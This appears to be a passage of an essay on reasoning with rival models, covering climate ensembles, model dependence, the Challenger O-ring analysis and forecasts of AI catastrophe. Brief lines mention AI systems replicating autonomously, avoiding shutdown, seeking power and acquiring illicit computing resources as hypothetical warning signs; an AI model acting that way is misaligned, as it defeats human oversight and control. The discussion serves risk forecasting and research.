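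A wide range of probabilities may also not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million in losses if a flood came. Evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%, so a range of 1% to 30% from the experts doesn't settle the decision. Someone following the maxmin rule would evacuate, but so would a Bayesian with a probability of 30%. Roussos and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of probabilities can lead to excessive caution, to the point that insurers would turn away much of today's hurricane business.

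This kind of caution can lead someone to refuse a sure profit. Suppose the probability of an event is between 30% and 60%. One ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the event happens, and another costs $50 and pays $100 if it doesn't. At the least favorable probability for each, the tickets are worth $30 and $40, so someone who applies the maxmin rule to each offer separately rejects both. Buying both would cost $90 and always pay $100, for a profit of $10. A person who knew about both offers could avoid the mistake by judging them together, but a large organization often makes related decisions in different offices or years.

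Setting the bounds takes judgment too. Someone has to decide whether the range ends at 30% or 40%, where medium confidence begins, how to divide an expert's doubt between N and I, or how much loss is acceptable. A Bayesian can also publish the spread of the models' results next to their average, which answers much of the complaint that averaging hides disagreement. The spread may not change the decision if the town must act today, but it can show that waiting for better evidence is worthwhile.

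An analyst can first work out the probability at which the decision would change. For the flood, the town should evacuate if the chance is above 5%. If the experts' estimates ranged from 8% to 30%, the town should evacuate whichever estimate was right, and a single probability would add nothing to that decision. If they ranged from 1% to 30%, somebody would have to judge whether the chance was above 5%.

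## Does agreement among models show that they are right?

If most of the experts' estimates in the flood example were above 5%, an official might side with the majority and evacuate the town. Whether that makes sense depends on why the estimates agree.

Agreement is sometimes very strong evidence. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin used thirteen methods to determine Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, calls this the most familiar example of its kind. The methods had different possible sources of error, so their agreement on a wrong number would have been a remarkable coincidence.

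Models of a single system usually have more in common than Perrin's methods did. In *Model Independence Day* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt describes two ways in which their agreement can mislead. Two models with different names may be nearly the same model, or two models developed separately may share a false assumption. The result can be a false consensus, agreement that comes from shared assumptions rather than independent support.

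### A small chance of a shared mistake

Suppose each model has an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether rainfall in a region will increase, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If one model predicts an increase, the odds of an increase are 4 to 1. If three models predict it and their errors are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

Now add a 10% chance that the models share an assumption that makes all of them predict an increase, whatever the truth.

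| Models, all predicting an increase | Odds if errors are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 30 | over a billion billion to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

The odds in the last column eventually fall because independent models that are right 80% of the time would rarely be unanimous, so thirty identical answers are a sign of the shared assumption. Unanimity is less suspicious when the models are more accurate. But even perfect models couldn't raise the odds above 10 to 1 in this example, because there would still be at least a 10% chance of seeing the same agreement if rainfall weren't going to increase.

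### The effective number of models

A similar limit applies to averages. Suppose n models estimate a quantity, each with an error that has mean zero and variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n = rs² + (1 − r)s²/n.

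More models shrink the term on the right but have no effect on rs². With independent errors, the variance would be s²/n, so the effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models that would do as well, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. It can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.

| Correlation r | 10 models | 30 models | Upper limit |
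|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The spread among the models doesn't reveal an error they all share, because that error moves every estimate by the same amount. Suppose 30 projections of warming have a standard deviation of 0.8°C. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.15°C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.81°C. The projections could look the same in both cases, so an analyst has to learn about the correlation from past errors or from how the models were built.

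A correlation of 0.5 between the errors of two climate models isn't extreme. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *ESD Reviews: Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, report that two research groups expect it even of independent models, if the real climate is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. This is because the models' errors are all measured against the same real climate. If that climate happens to be unusually cool, nearly all the models will be too warm. Shared code and assumptions would raise the correlation further.

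### Family trees

According to Schmidt, the average of many climate models is generally more accurate than any one of them, but it stops improving after 10 or 15 models. This suggests that the models share some errors, because independent errors would keep canceling as more models were added.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, inferred how models were related from their output alone. They compared how surface temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in control simulations, in which influences such as greenhouse gases stay constant. A clustering program then arranged the models in a family tree by similarity. Models from the same institution appeared close together, as did models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

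Another way to find out how models are related is to trace their code. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used published documentation to work out the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the last three phases of CMIP, the international model comparison project. They focused on the atmosphere and found 12 main families. Drawing the boundaries between families takes judgment. In a 2022 draft, Kuma and colleagues counted 14 families and separated the two largest, even though both descend from one model that split in the 1980s.

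The three largest model families make up about 70% of the CMIP6 ensemble, compared with 52% of CMIP5, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). Families can grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Kuma's team notes in its draft that models with public or widely licensed code have many descendants, while few centers other than the original one use models with private code.

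All six CMIP6 models in the family descended from a British atmospheric model are more sensitive to carbon dioxide than average. Weighting models by ancestry lowered the average climate sensitivity of CMIP6 by about 0.25°C. In the draft, the weighting also cut the gap between the CMIP6 and CMIP5 averages from 0.47°C to 0.06°C. The "hot model" problem in CMIP6 may come partly from counting some families many times. But the same weighting widened the gap between the two phases in how much heat doubled carbon dioxide traps, so ancestry doesn't explain all the differences between them.

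Models from the same family don't always give similar results. In the CMIP6 analysis, the two largest families have 17 and 14 models, and the climate sensitivities within each are spread widely on both sides of the average. Modelers tune each model separately, which can change its behavior substantially even when the code is the same.

### Counting the independent models

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how much independent information there was in 24 models from an earlier phase. For 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, they mapped the difference between each model's simulation of 1979–1999 and the observed climate. They then measured how similar the models' error maps were.

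After subtracting the error pattern they shared, the models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models by one method and 9 by another. With the shared error left in, the first method gave only three or four. These lower figures are more relevant to the accuracy of an average, because averaging can't remove the shared error.

Their formula, unlike the one for averages, uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, it reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)r²), which gives a larger result than the formula for averages because r is squared. Under that simplifying assumption, a value of three or four for 24 models implies a correlation of about 0.5, so for averaging, the 24 models were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

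Closely related models explain little of the similarity in the models' errors. Removing six models that each had a close relative in the set raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, so most of the similarity was spread across the whole set. Pennell and Reichler suspect that this similarity also narrows the range of projections, but their evidence concerns the present climate, and models with similar errors today could still respond differently to more carbon dioxide.

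### What counts as dependence

Family trees and error maps measure different things. Abramowitz and colleagues compare three definitions of dependence and find problems with each.

| Definition of dependence | Information needed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestry | Each model's code or history | Treats well-established physics in common as if it were a weakness |
| Similar output | Results of the same experiments | Different mechanisms can produce the same result, and accurate models resemble each other |
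| Correlated errors | Reliable observations | The answer can change with the set of observations |

Models should agree where the evidence is clear, so it isn't a concern that many of them use the same equations for the motion of fluids. Agreement can mislead when observations don't settle how to represent a process, because every center might have made the same doubtful choice. Dependence between models also varies with the question, since two models with the same ocean component may be nearly independent on one subject and almost identical on another.

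The review therefore recommends testing any correction for dependence on data that the analyst didn't use to set it. In work by Herger, a member of the review team, choosing models by their accuracy alone sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random. In tests that treated one model's future as the truth, a subset chosen for its accuracy on average temperatures from 1956 to 2013 also did well for the rest of the century, but one chosen for its accuracy on the temperature trend did not. Such tests can't expose an error that all the models share, so Abramowitz and colleagues regard passing one as necessary but not sufficient.

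### Parker and Lloyd

Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examines several arguments that agreement among climate models should increase confidence in their projections, and calls the findings "disappointing." One argument would work if scientists could expect the set to include at least one model that is adequate for the question, since a unanimous prediction would then have to be right. Scientists can't expect this of an ensemble of opportunity like CMIP, whose models omit some processes and share risky simplifications. Parker concludes that agreement alone on an interesting claim about the future doesn't show that the claim is likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. Other evidence may still support the claim.

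Lloyd defends a different inference, which combines several kinds of evidence. A group of models can share a "causal core", here the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat, while representing clouds, ocean mixing and other processes differently. Laboratory experiments since the 19th century support the core, and observations give some support to each of the different treatments of clouds and oceans. The models also reproduce past temperatures. In one comparison, 58 simulations that included greenhouse gases, run with 14 models, matched the 20th century's warming of about 0.8°C well. Another 19 simulations, run with five models, included only natural causes such as volcanoes and were too cool.

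The variety matters because any one model might match the record through a lucky choice about clouds. If models that make many different choices all match it, the core they share is probably the reason. Lloyd accepts that many climate models are variants of each other and so can't serve as independent measurements the way Perrin's methods did.

Parker and Lloyd can both be right, because Parker asks about predictions and Lloyd mainly about causes. Lloyd illustrates the difference with measles, where exposure to the virus explains every case but is a poor predictor of who will fall ill. The models' success is good evidence that greenhouse gases caused recent warming. It is much weaker evidence about whether doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2.5°C or 4.5°C, because this warming depends heavily on clouds, and models with the same core give different estimates of it.

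Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks that critics ask for more independence than they need. Suppose every model gives a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Dethier breaks down the evidence for the claim that the true value is in that range, compared with the claim that it isn't:

combined likelihood ratio = (product of the models' separate ratios) × S(in range)/S(not in range).

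A model's ratio is the probability of its result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. S measures how much more likely the results are to occur together than if they were independent. In the rainfall example with three models and a possible shared mistake, the separate ratios multiply to about 25 and the S terms cut this to 5.2, so the agreement still favors an increase in rainfall. For agreement to count against a claim, the shared error would have to outweigh all the separate ratios combined, or some model would have to be less accurate than a coin toss.

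Agreement is much less useful for choosing between overlapping ranges. If all the results fall between 2 and 4.5°C, they fit both a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and a range of 2 to 5°C. Dethier argues that most open questions in climate science require choices like this, so the problem is with counting agreement and not necessarily with the models. That seems right but incomplete. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.01 counts as support, and a planner needs to know how strong the support is, which depends on the chance that the models share a mistake.

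### 241 language models

Models can agree without being independent, and a recent study of language models is an unusually clear example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came word for word from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

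| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

If the 241 answers had independent errors, their mean would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the mean would be about as precise as the mean of two independent answers.

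Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments. The training data may have included the survey question and published answers to it, and 18% of the language models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' alignment training. Newer language models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for those released before March 5, 2026, perhaps because they share more training data or similar alignment methods.

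Copying may not be the only explanation, because more expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk says newer AI systems may have more information about their own abilities, but that the results don't show this.

Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers withhold published estimates from the training data, and whether the answers change with the AI systems' measured capabilities. If the answers clustered around 10% only when the training data included the published figures, the agreement would be very little evidence that 10% is right. If they stayed near 10% without those figures, the language models would be less likely to be copying the number. But they would still have learned from many of the same arguments about AI, so they could share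 any mistake in those arguments.

### Remedies

The mildest remedy is to give near-duplicates less weight, as the similarity term in climate weights does. The analyst needs a measure of similarity and a rule for deciding when models are too similar. Kuma's team used ancestry, dividing each ancestor's weight among its descendants at every split, so a model from a heavily divided branch gets less weight than one from a branch that never split. A drawback, acknowledged in the draft, is that a center may have chosen to build on an existing model because it was good, in which case reducing the weight of that model's descendants penalizes quality.

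A simpler rule is to keep one model per family or institution. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend one per institution for general purposes, and report that in CMIP5 this gave results reasonably close to those of more elaborate methods. The analyst needs to know where institution is a poor guide to similarity, since different centers sometimes submit near-copies and one center may run two very different models. The rule also discards information when a family is as varied as the two largest in CMIP6. Pennell and Reichler found that removing closely related models leaves most of the shared error in place.

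Deliberately building different models can reduce the error they share. Suppose ten equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of 0.5. Their average is then as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent models. Adding ten more of the same kind would raise that number to only 1.9. Adding one equally accurate model with an independent error would raise it to 2.8 if the analyst gave the new model about 35% of the weight, but to only about 2.2 if all eleven models had equal weight.

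Modeling centers have little reason to provide this variety, because each wants its own model to be as accurate as possible. Suppose ten centers replace their own ocean components with a better one that they all share. If each model's typical error falls from 1 to 0.9 but the correlation between the models' errors rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ensemble average becomes less accurate, with its typical error rising from 0.53 to 0.67.

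Building a different model also requires the most knowledge, because someone has to notice which shared assumption is doubtful and think of a plausible alternative. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider did this when they added safety arguments that would hold even if black holes didn't evaporate. For oil in 1980, an eleventh model in which Saudi Arabia stopped propping up the price would have added more than another ten variants of the existing models.

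## Can evidence tell the rival models apart?

A model in which Saudi Arabia stopped supporting the oil price would have improved the 1980 forecast only if the analyst had given it a reasonable weight. Data can supply that weight when the models predict different observations. When they predict nearly the same observations and disagree only about a rare event, the weights mostly reflect what the analyst believed before seeing the data, which is called prior dominance.

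### When starting beliefs decide the estimate

For two models, Bayes' theorem gives

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Suppose an optimistic model puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1%, a pessimistic one puts it at 40%, and a year then passes without a serious accident. The optimistic model rated such a year almost certain and the pessimistic model gave it a probability of 83%, so the evidence favors the optimistic model by 1.2 to 1.

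An analyst who started at 50-50 now gives the pessimistic model a weight of 0.45, which lowers the weighted average from 20.5% to about 19%. Another analyst, who started with 10% on the pessimistic model, now gives it 0.085, which lowers the average from 4.9% to about 4%. The two agree about what each model predicts and about what happened, but the quiet year changed each analyst's average by much less than the gap between the two averages.

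| Bayes factor for the optimistic model | Starting at 10% on the pessimistic model | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 4.9% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| 1.2 | 4.3% | 18.7% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The Bayes factor multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the first two analysts' odds differ by a factor of nine regardless of the evidence. Their averages converge only because strong evidence pushes both weights toward zero. If each quiet year cut the odds by another factor of 1.2, the analyst who started at 50-50 would need about 12 quiet years to reach the 10% at which the other started.

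### The Challenger launch

The data on the space shuttle Challenger settled one question about the O-rings but did little to answer another. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets had three field joints, each with a primary and a secondary O-ring. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would make the rings more likely to fail. The properties of rubber gave them good reason to expect this, but some of the people involved in the decision thought that temperature had no effect.

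The 23 earlier flights, all launched at 53°F to 81°F, gave 138 yes-or-no observations of whether a joint's primary O-ring had eroded. The forecast for this launch was 31°F. In 1989, Dalal and colleagues published an analysis relating erosion to temperature with a single logistic curve. Draper's six structures differed in the shape of the curve, how temperature entered it, and whether leak-test pressure mattered. All six started with equal weights.

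| Structure | Weight after the data | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Probit curve, temperature | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Logistic curve, temperature | 0.286 | 0.90 |
| Complementary log-log curve, temperature | 0.282 | 0.97 |
| Logistic curve, temperature and leak-test pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| Logistic curve, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.54 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 0.05 |

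These are the probabilities that the primary O-ring in a given joint erodes. The probability of losing the shuttle was lower, because a joint failed only if its rings also suffered a second kind of damage.

The data support the logistic curve 57 times as strongly as the "no effect" structure. A recalculation from Draper's table shows that even an official who started out 90% sure that temperature had no effect should have ended up less than 20% sure, and put the probability of erosion at 31°F at about 0.7.

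But the data hardly distinguish between the three simple temperature curves, because the curves nearly coincide above 53°F. The flights also provided little evidence about erosion in the cold. Under the structure with a squared term, for example, erosion at 31°F was probably either almost certain or almost impossible, and the data only weakly indicated which.

Draper's combined estimate has a 90% interval of 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 in the earlier analysis. It contains about as much information as a single observation at 31°F would, whereas the earlier estimate implied the equivalent of three. Draper found that allowing for the other structures strengthened the earlier conclusion that the risk of launching was unacceptable.

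Some of the information came from knowledge of rubber rather than from the flights. John Pratt thought a plot of the data showed almost nothing about the chance of erosion at 31°F, except that it was at least 10% or so if cold never makes a joint safer. The statistician Michael Lavine had earlier assumed little more than that cold never makes a joint safer and that the joints are independent, and he could only place the best estimate between 33% and 100%.

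### More data of the same kind

More warm-weather flights could have made the analysis worse. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Lavine pointed out that as these flights accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever structure fits best above 53°F, and its parameters are estimated very precisely. The calculated uncertainty at 31°F then shrinks toward zero, although nobody has learned anything about cold launches.

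Draper replied that the list of structures has to become finer as the data grow. This prevents false certainty only if the additions include structures that make the same predictions in warm weather but different ones in the cold. The relative weights of those structures then depend on the prior, because the data can't distinguish between them.

Such structures will always exist, because the number of possible models grows much faster than the amount of data. Draper concludes that nobody can count on the data to "swamp the prior" about which structure is right.

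Suppose, as an extreme case, that an analyst tries to be neutral by treating all 1,024 possible sequences of ten yes-or-no outcomes as equally likely. After nine successes in a row, two sequences remain, one ending in success and the other in failure, so the chance of a tenth success is still 50%. An analyst who assumes independent trials with an unknown constant success rate, and starts with a uniform prior on that rate, would put the chance at 10/11, or about 91%. The second analyst can learn from the nine successes only by making a structural assumption that the data didn't supply.

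David Madigan objected that giving every model the same prior probability had worked well in practice. Draper thought it had worked because Madigan's problems involved a limited set of models, such as regressions with different subsets of the same variables. This seems right, so success in those problems is weak evidence about problems where the experts disagree about which causes to include.

### The case against a single probability of AI catastrophe

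*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about catastrophes from AI. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks lead to about the same value given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid striking the Earth is canonical even though nobody has witnessed such an impact, because measurements of orbits bear directly on it and astronomers agree on how to use them. According to the essay, the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

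The essay compares a framework to a programming language, which makes some ideas short to express and others long. It gives two descriptions of the development of advanced AI, only to illustrate different starting points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. The essay notes that Bostrom considered risks ranging from 1% to 99%.

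In algorithmic information theory, a model's prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. If the earlier model with a 40% probability of catastrophe is five bits shorter than the 1% model in one framework and five bits longer in another, the prior odds are 32 to 1 in its favor in the first and 32 to 1 against it in the second. The average probabilities of catastrophe are then about 39% and 2%. Adding moderate models may not help, because a change of framework can make a whole group of high-risk models simpler and a whole group of low-risk ones more complicated. The number of bits needed to translate between the frameworks limits how far apart the odds can be, so the argument doesn't imply that any probability is as good as any other.

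The essay gives two reasons why the evidence won't overcome this difference. One is that both frameworks predict the history of AI so far about equally well, so the Bayes factor between them stays close to 1 and the probability of catastrophe stays near its prior value. The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change this.

The other reason is that a single observation can raise the estimated risk in one framework and lower it in the other. Suppose a new AI system finds a large number of previously unknown security flaws in software. The estimate rises in one framework because AI capabilities are outrunning human control, and falls in the other because the warning leads governments to regulate. The essay models the gap between the frameworks as a random walk. If more than half of the observations widen the gap, the frameworks may never agree. If fewer than half do,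 they eventually agree, but it can take a long time. With a gap of five bits and steps of 0.1 bit, agreement takes an average of 50 observations if none of them widen the gap, 250 if 40% do and 2,500 if 49% do.

The definition of the event can also make it hard to test rival models against each other. If a catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm one, since humanity might recover later. Any workable test must therefore misclassify some futures, and people with different frameworks may choose different tests. This problem doesn't apply to an event with a deadline, such as the death of most people by 2100.

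### Which steps hold

One commenter objected that aliens who had never seen a meteor hit their planet could still use physics to predict the result if their telescopes showed one the size of the Moon approaching. The commenter thought AI was similar, because both sides argue from models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and everyday evidence bears on all of those.

The essay's author replied that the aliens know the mechanism, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism. A lot of data doesn't help unless the competing models give it different probabilities. The author conceded that some frameworks predict some things better than others, but argued that parts of a framework can be replaced. Someone who misjudged the speed of AI progress can adopt a better account of it and keep the same view about catastrophe.

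The essay is right that if two models assign the same probability to all the evidence, the evidence can't change their relative weights. Whether real models of AI do this is an empirical question, and the essay mostly assumes the answer.

The claim about a thousand years is too strong. Suppose one model gives a 40% chance per century to a catastrophe that would leave survivors to record it, and another model gives it 1%. Ten centuries without the catastrophe would favor the second model by about 150 to 1, but one century would favor it by only 1.65 to 1. The essay is therefore right that we will learn little from the absence of catastrophe alone in time for it to be useful.

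A model also loses some weight when a failed part is replaced, because the correction came after the result and doesn't count as a prediction. But if the failed part had little to do with the danger, the lost weight should hardly affect the estimated risk. The dispute therefore depends on how closely the testable parts of a model are connected to the part about catastrophe.

A 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity provides some evidence on this. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results, for 38 of the 172 questions. AI progressed faster than either group expected, but the experts were less surprised.

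| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

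If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true factor is much smaller because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four. Everyday evidence still distinguished between views about the speed of progress, as the commenter expected.

The evidence did not yet distinguish between views about catastrophe. Across all the resolved questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with the size of the existential risks they predicted. This fits the essay's claim that the parts of a model can vary independently, but the test was weak, because many of the questions were about climate technology or weapons, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued.

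The argument about opposite reactions is valid, but it restricts both sides more than the essay suggests. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the estimate they expect, on average, to hold after seeing the evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks a wave of software flaws is as likely as not, and would lower the estimate to 8% after seeing one. That person must raise it to 12% if no wave occurs, and so must treat a year without alarming discoveries as evidence of greater risk.

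The two sides in this example also disagree about whether governments will respond to the warning, which can be observed. If no regulation follows within a few years, the person who lowered the estimate should raise it again. A random walk doesn't capture this, because it treats the later evidence as unrelated to the reason for the earlier disagreement. The essay also doesn't estimate how often evidence widens the gap, and the predicted time to agreement depends on that.

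### Reporting the result for different priors

When the data can't determine the weights, an analyst can at least show how much they matter. Andrew Grieve, another of the paper's discussants, noted that not everyone would give the six Challenger structures equal weight, and recommended reporting the results as a function of the prior. Grieve had charted this for a trial of an angina treatment. The chart showed that readers could conclude the treatment worked only if they were already very sure that its effect didn't change between the trial's two periods.

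Draper agreed, and wanted software that would let readers vary the weights and see how the answer changed. In the Challenger analysis, Draper had found that doubling or halving any one structure's starting weight made little difference to the conclusions.

For the models with catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 40%, the report could state that the average after the quiet year exceeds 10% only if the pessimistic model's starting weight was above about 26%. People who disagree about the average can then argue about whether 26% is too high a starting weight, instead of about a number that mixes their priors with the evidence.

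### Choosing observations that discriminate

A better remedy is to look for an observation to which the models give very different probabilities. Suppose the pessimistic model gives a warning sign a 60% chance of appearing within two years, while the optimistic model gives it 5%. If the sign appears, it favors the pessimistic model by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, its absence favors the optimistic model by 2.4 to 1, about as much as nearly five quiet years would. Analysts who started with weights of 50% and 10% on the pessimistic model would reach averages of about 37% and 23% if the sign appeared, and about 13% and 3% if it didn't.

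The essay similarly suggests that people with rival frameworks agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources. They would also agree in advance on which way that event should move their estimates, because otherwise each side could interpret the result in its own favor.

Questions whose answers would help tell rival models apart are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 attempt in which eleven people concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10%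 to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer should narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

Logic partly explains that small effect. People who are already confident of the answer to a question have allowed for it in their estimates, so the answer they expect will barely change those estimates, though an unexpected one can still change them a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

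The two groups also differed in which questions they would find most informative. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A study that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other, so a set of questions is likely to be more useful than any single one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a method for building such a set, in which experts arrange informative forecasting questions in a simplified network of probabilities.

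For some problems, the models' forecasts diverge enough over time for new data to tell them apart. Suppose there are 100 cases of a new disease and the number initially doubles every year. Unlimited doubling gives 800 cases after three years, while a curve that levels off at 10,000 gives about 750. After six years the forecasts are 6,400 and 3,900, and after ten they are about 102,000 and 9,100. Draper's advice on the AIDS forecasts from the late 1980s relied on this kind of divergence. He suggested that the government begin with hospitals it could convert to other uses, then reassess in 1990, when some of the forecasts would already have proved implausible.

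### Testing components separately

Engineers could have tested cold O-rings without a launch, and such a test could have been far more informative than another warm flight. Draper notes that nobody seems to have had adequate studies of how the rubber lost its resilience between 53°F and 31°F. After 138 observations, the complementary log-log curve had 4.5 times the weight of the structure with a squared term. If one joint had shown no erosion in a realistic test at 31°F, that result alone would have favored the squared-term structure by 16 to 1, enough to reverse the ranking of the two models.

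The same approach can narrow a disagreement about a catastrophe that requires several things to go wrong. Suppose the catastrophe requires that AI systems become powerful enough to cause it, that they pursue harmful goals, and that society fails to stop them.

| | Powerful enough | Harmful goals | Society fails | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 40% |
| Optimistic model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% |
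| Pessimistic model after tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Optimistic model after tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% |

If evidence led both sides to agree on 0.8 for the first component and 0.5 for the second, their estimates would differ by a factor of about six instead of forty.

Timing may be one of the easier parts of the disagreement to test. The two groups in the 2023 project were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years, with median probabilities of 40% and 30% for a set of severe harms from AI. But their median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. Progress over the next decade should provide evidence on this difference.

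In the example, all of the remaining factor of six comes from whether society would fail to stop a powerful system with harmful goals. Exercises and smaller incidents provide some evidence about that, but like the warm flights, they cover only part of the range, so someone still has to judge whether a response that worked against a weaker system would work against a much stronger one.

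## How often does the truth fall outside every model?

Evidence that helps choose between the models on a list is no help if all of them are wrong. One way to decide how much probability to leave for "none of these" is to check how often past outcomes fell outside the ranges that similar sets of models gave. That rate should be compared with the rate expected from a sound set of models, since some outcomes will fall outside its ranges too.

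Suppose N models give independent estimates of a quantity, and the truth behaves like one more of them. The truth is then equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 values, so the chance that it is the lowest or highest, and therefore outside the models' range, is 2/(N + 1). That chance is 18% with ten models, as in the 1980 oil study, and about 13% with 15, the figure that Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva give in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* for a logic tree with 15 branches.

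Sound forecasts also miss sometimes when they are made repeatedly. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* calculates the chance of a miss for yearly forecasts of atmospheric carbon dioxide, with a range of two standard deviations on either side. If the forecasts are sound, the actual figure has about a 4% chance of falling outside the range in any one year, but a 37% chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

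### Records of past misses

In at least one large test, intervals from averaged models missed the true value more often than they should have. *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* tested the models on 93 fault segments by removing the latest known earthquake on each and forecasting its date from the earlier ones. The averaged models' 95% intervals missed the date on 14 segments, about three times the expected number. A single model, in which earthquakes occur at random at a constant average rate, missed only four, but its intervals were twice as wide on average.

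An analyst could use this record to set the share for "none of these." Let q be the share of cases in which the whole set of models fails, and c the chance that the outcome then lands outside the interval. The miss rate is

0.05(1 − q) + cq.

If the miss rate is 15%, q is about 11% when every failure produces a miss and about 22% when only half do. Either figure could be the chance of failure in the fallback formula. But 14 misses in 93 cases are consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 24%. The misses could also occur because all the intervals are somewhat too narrow, and widening them would then be the remedy.

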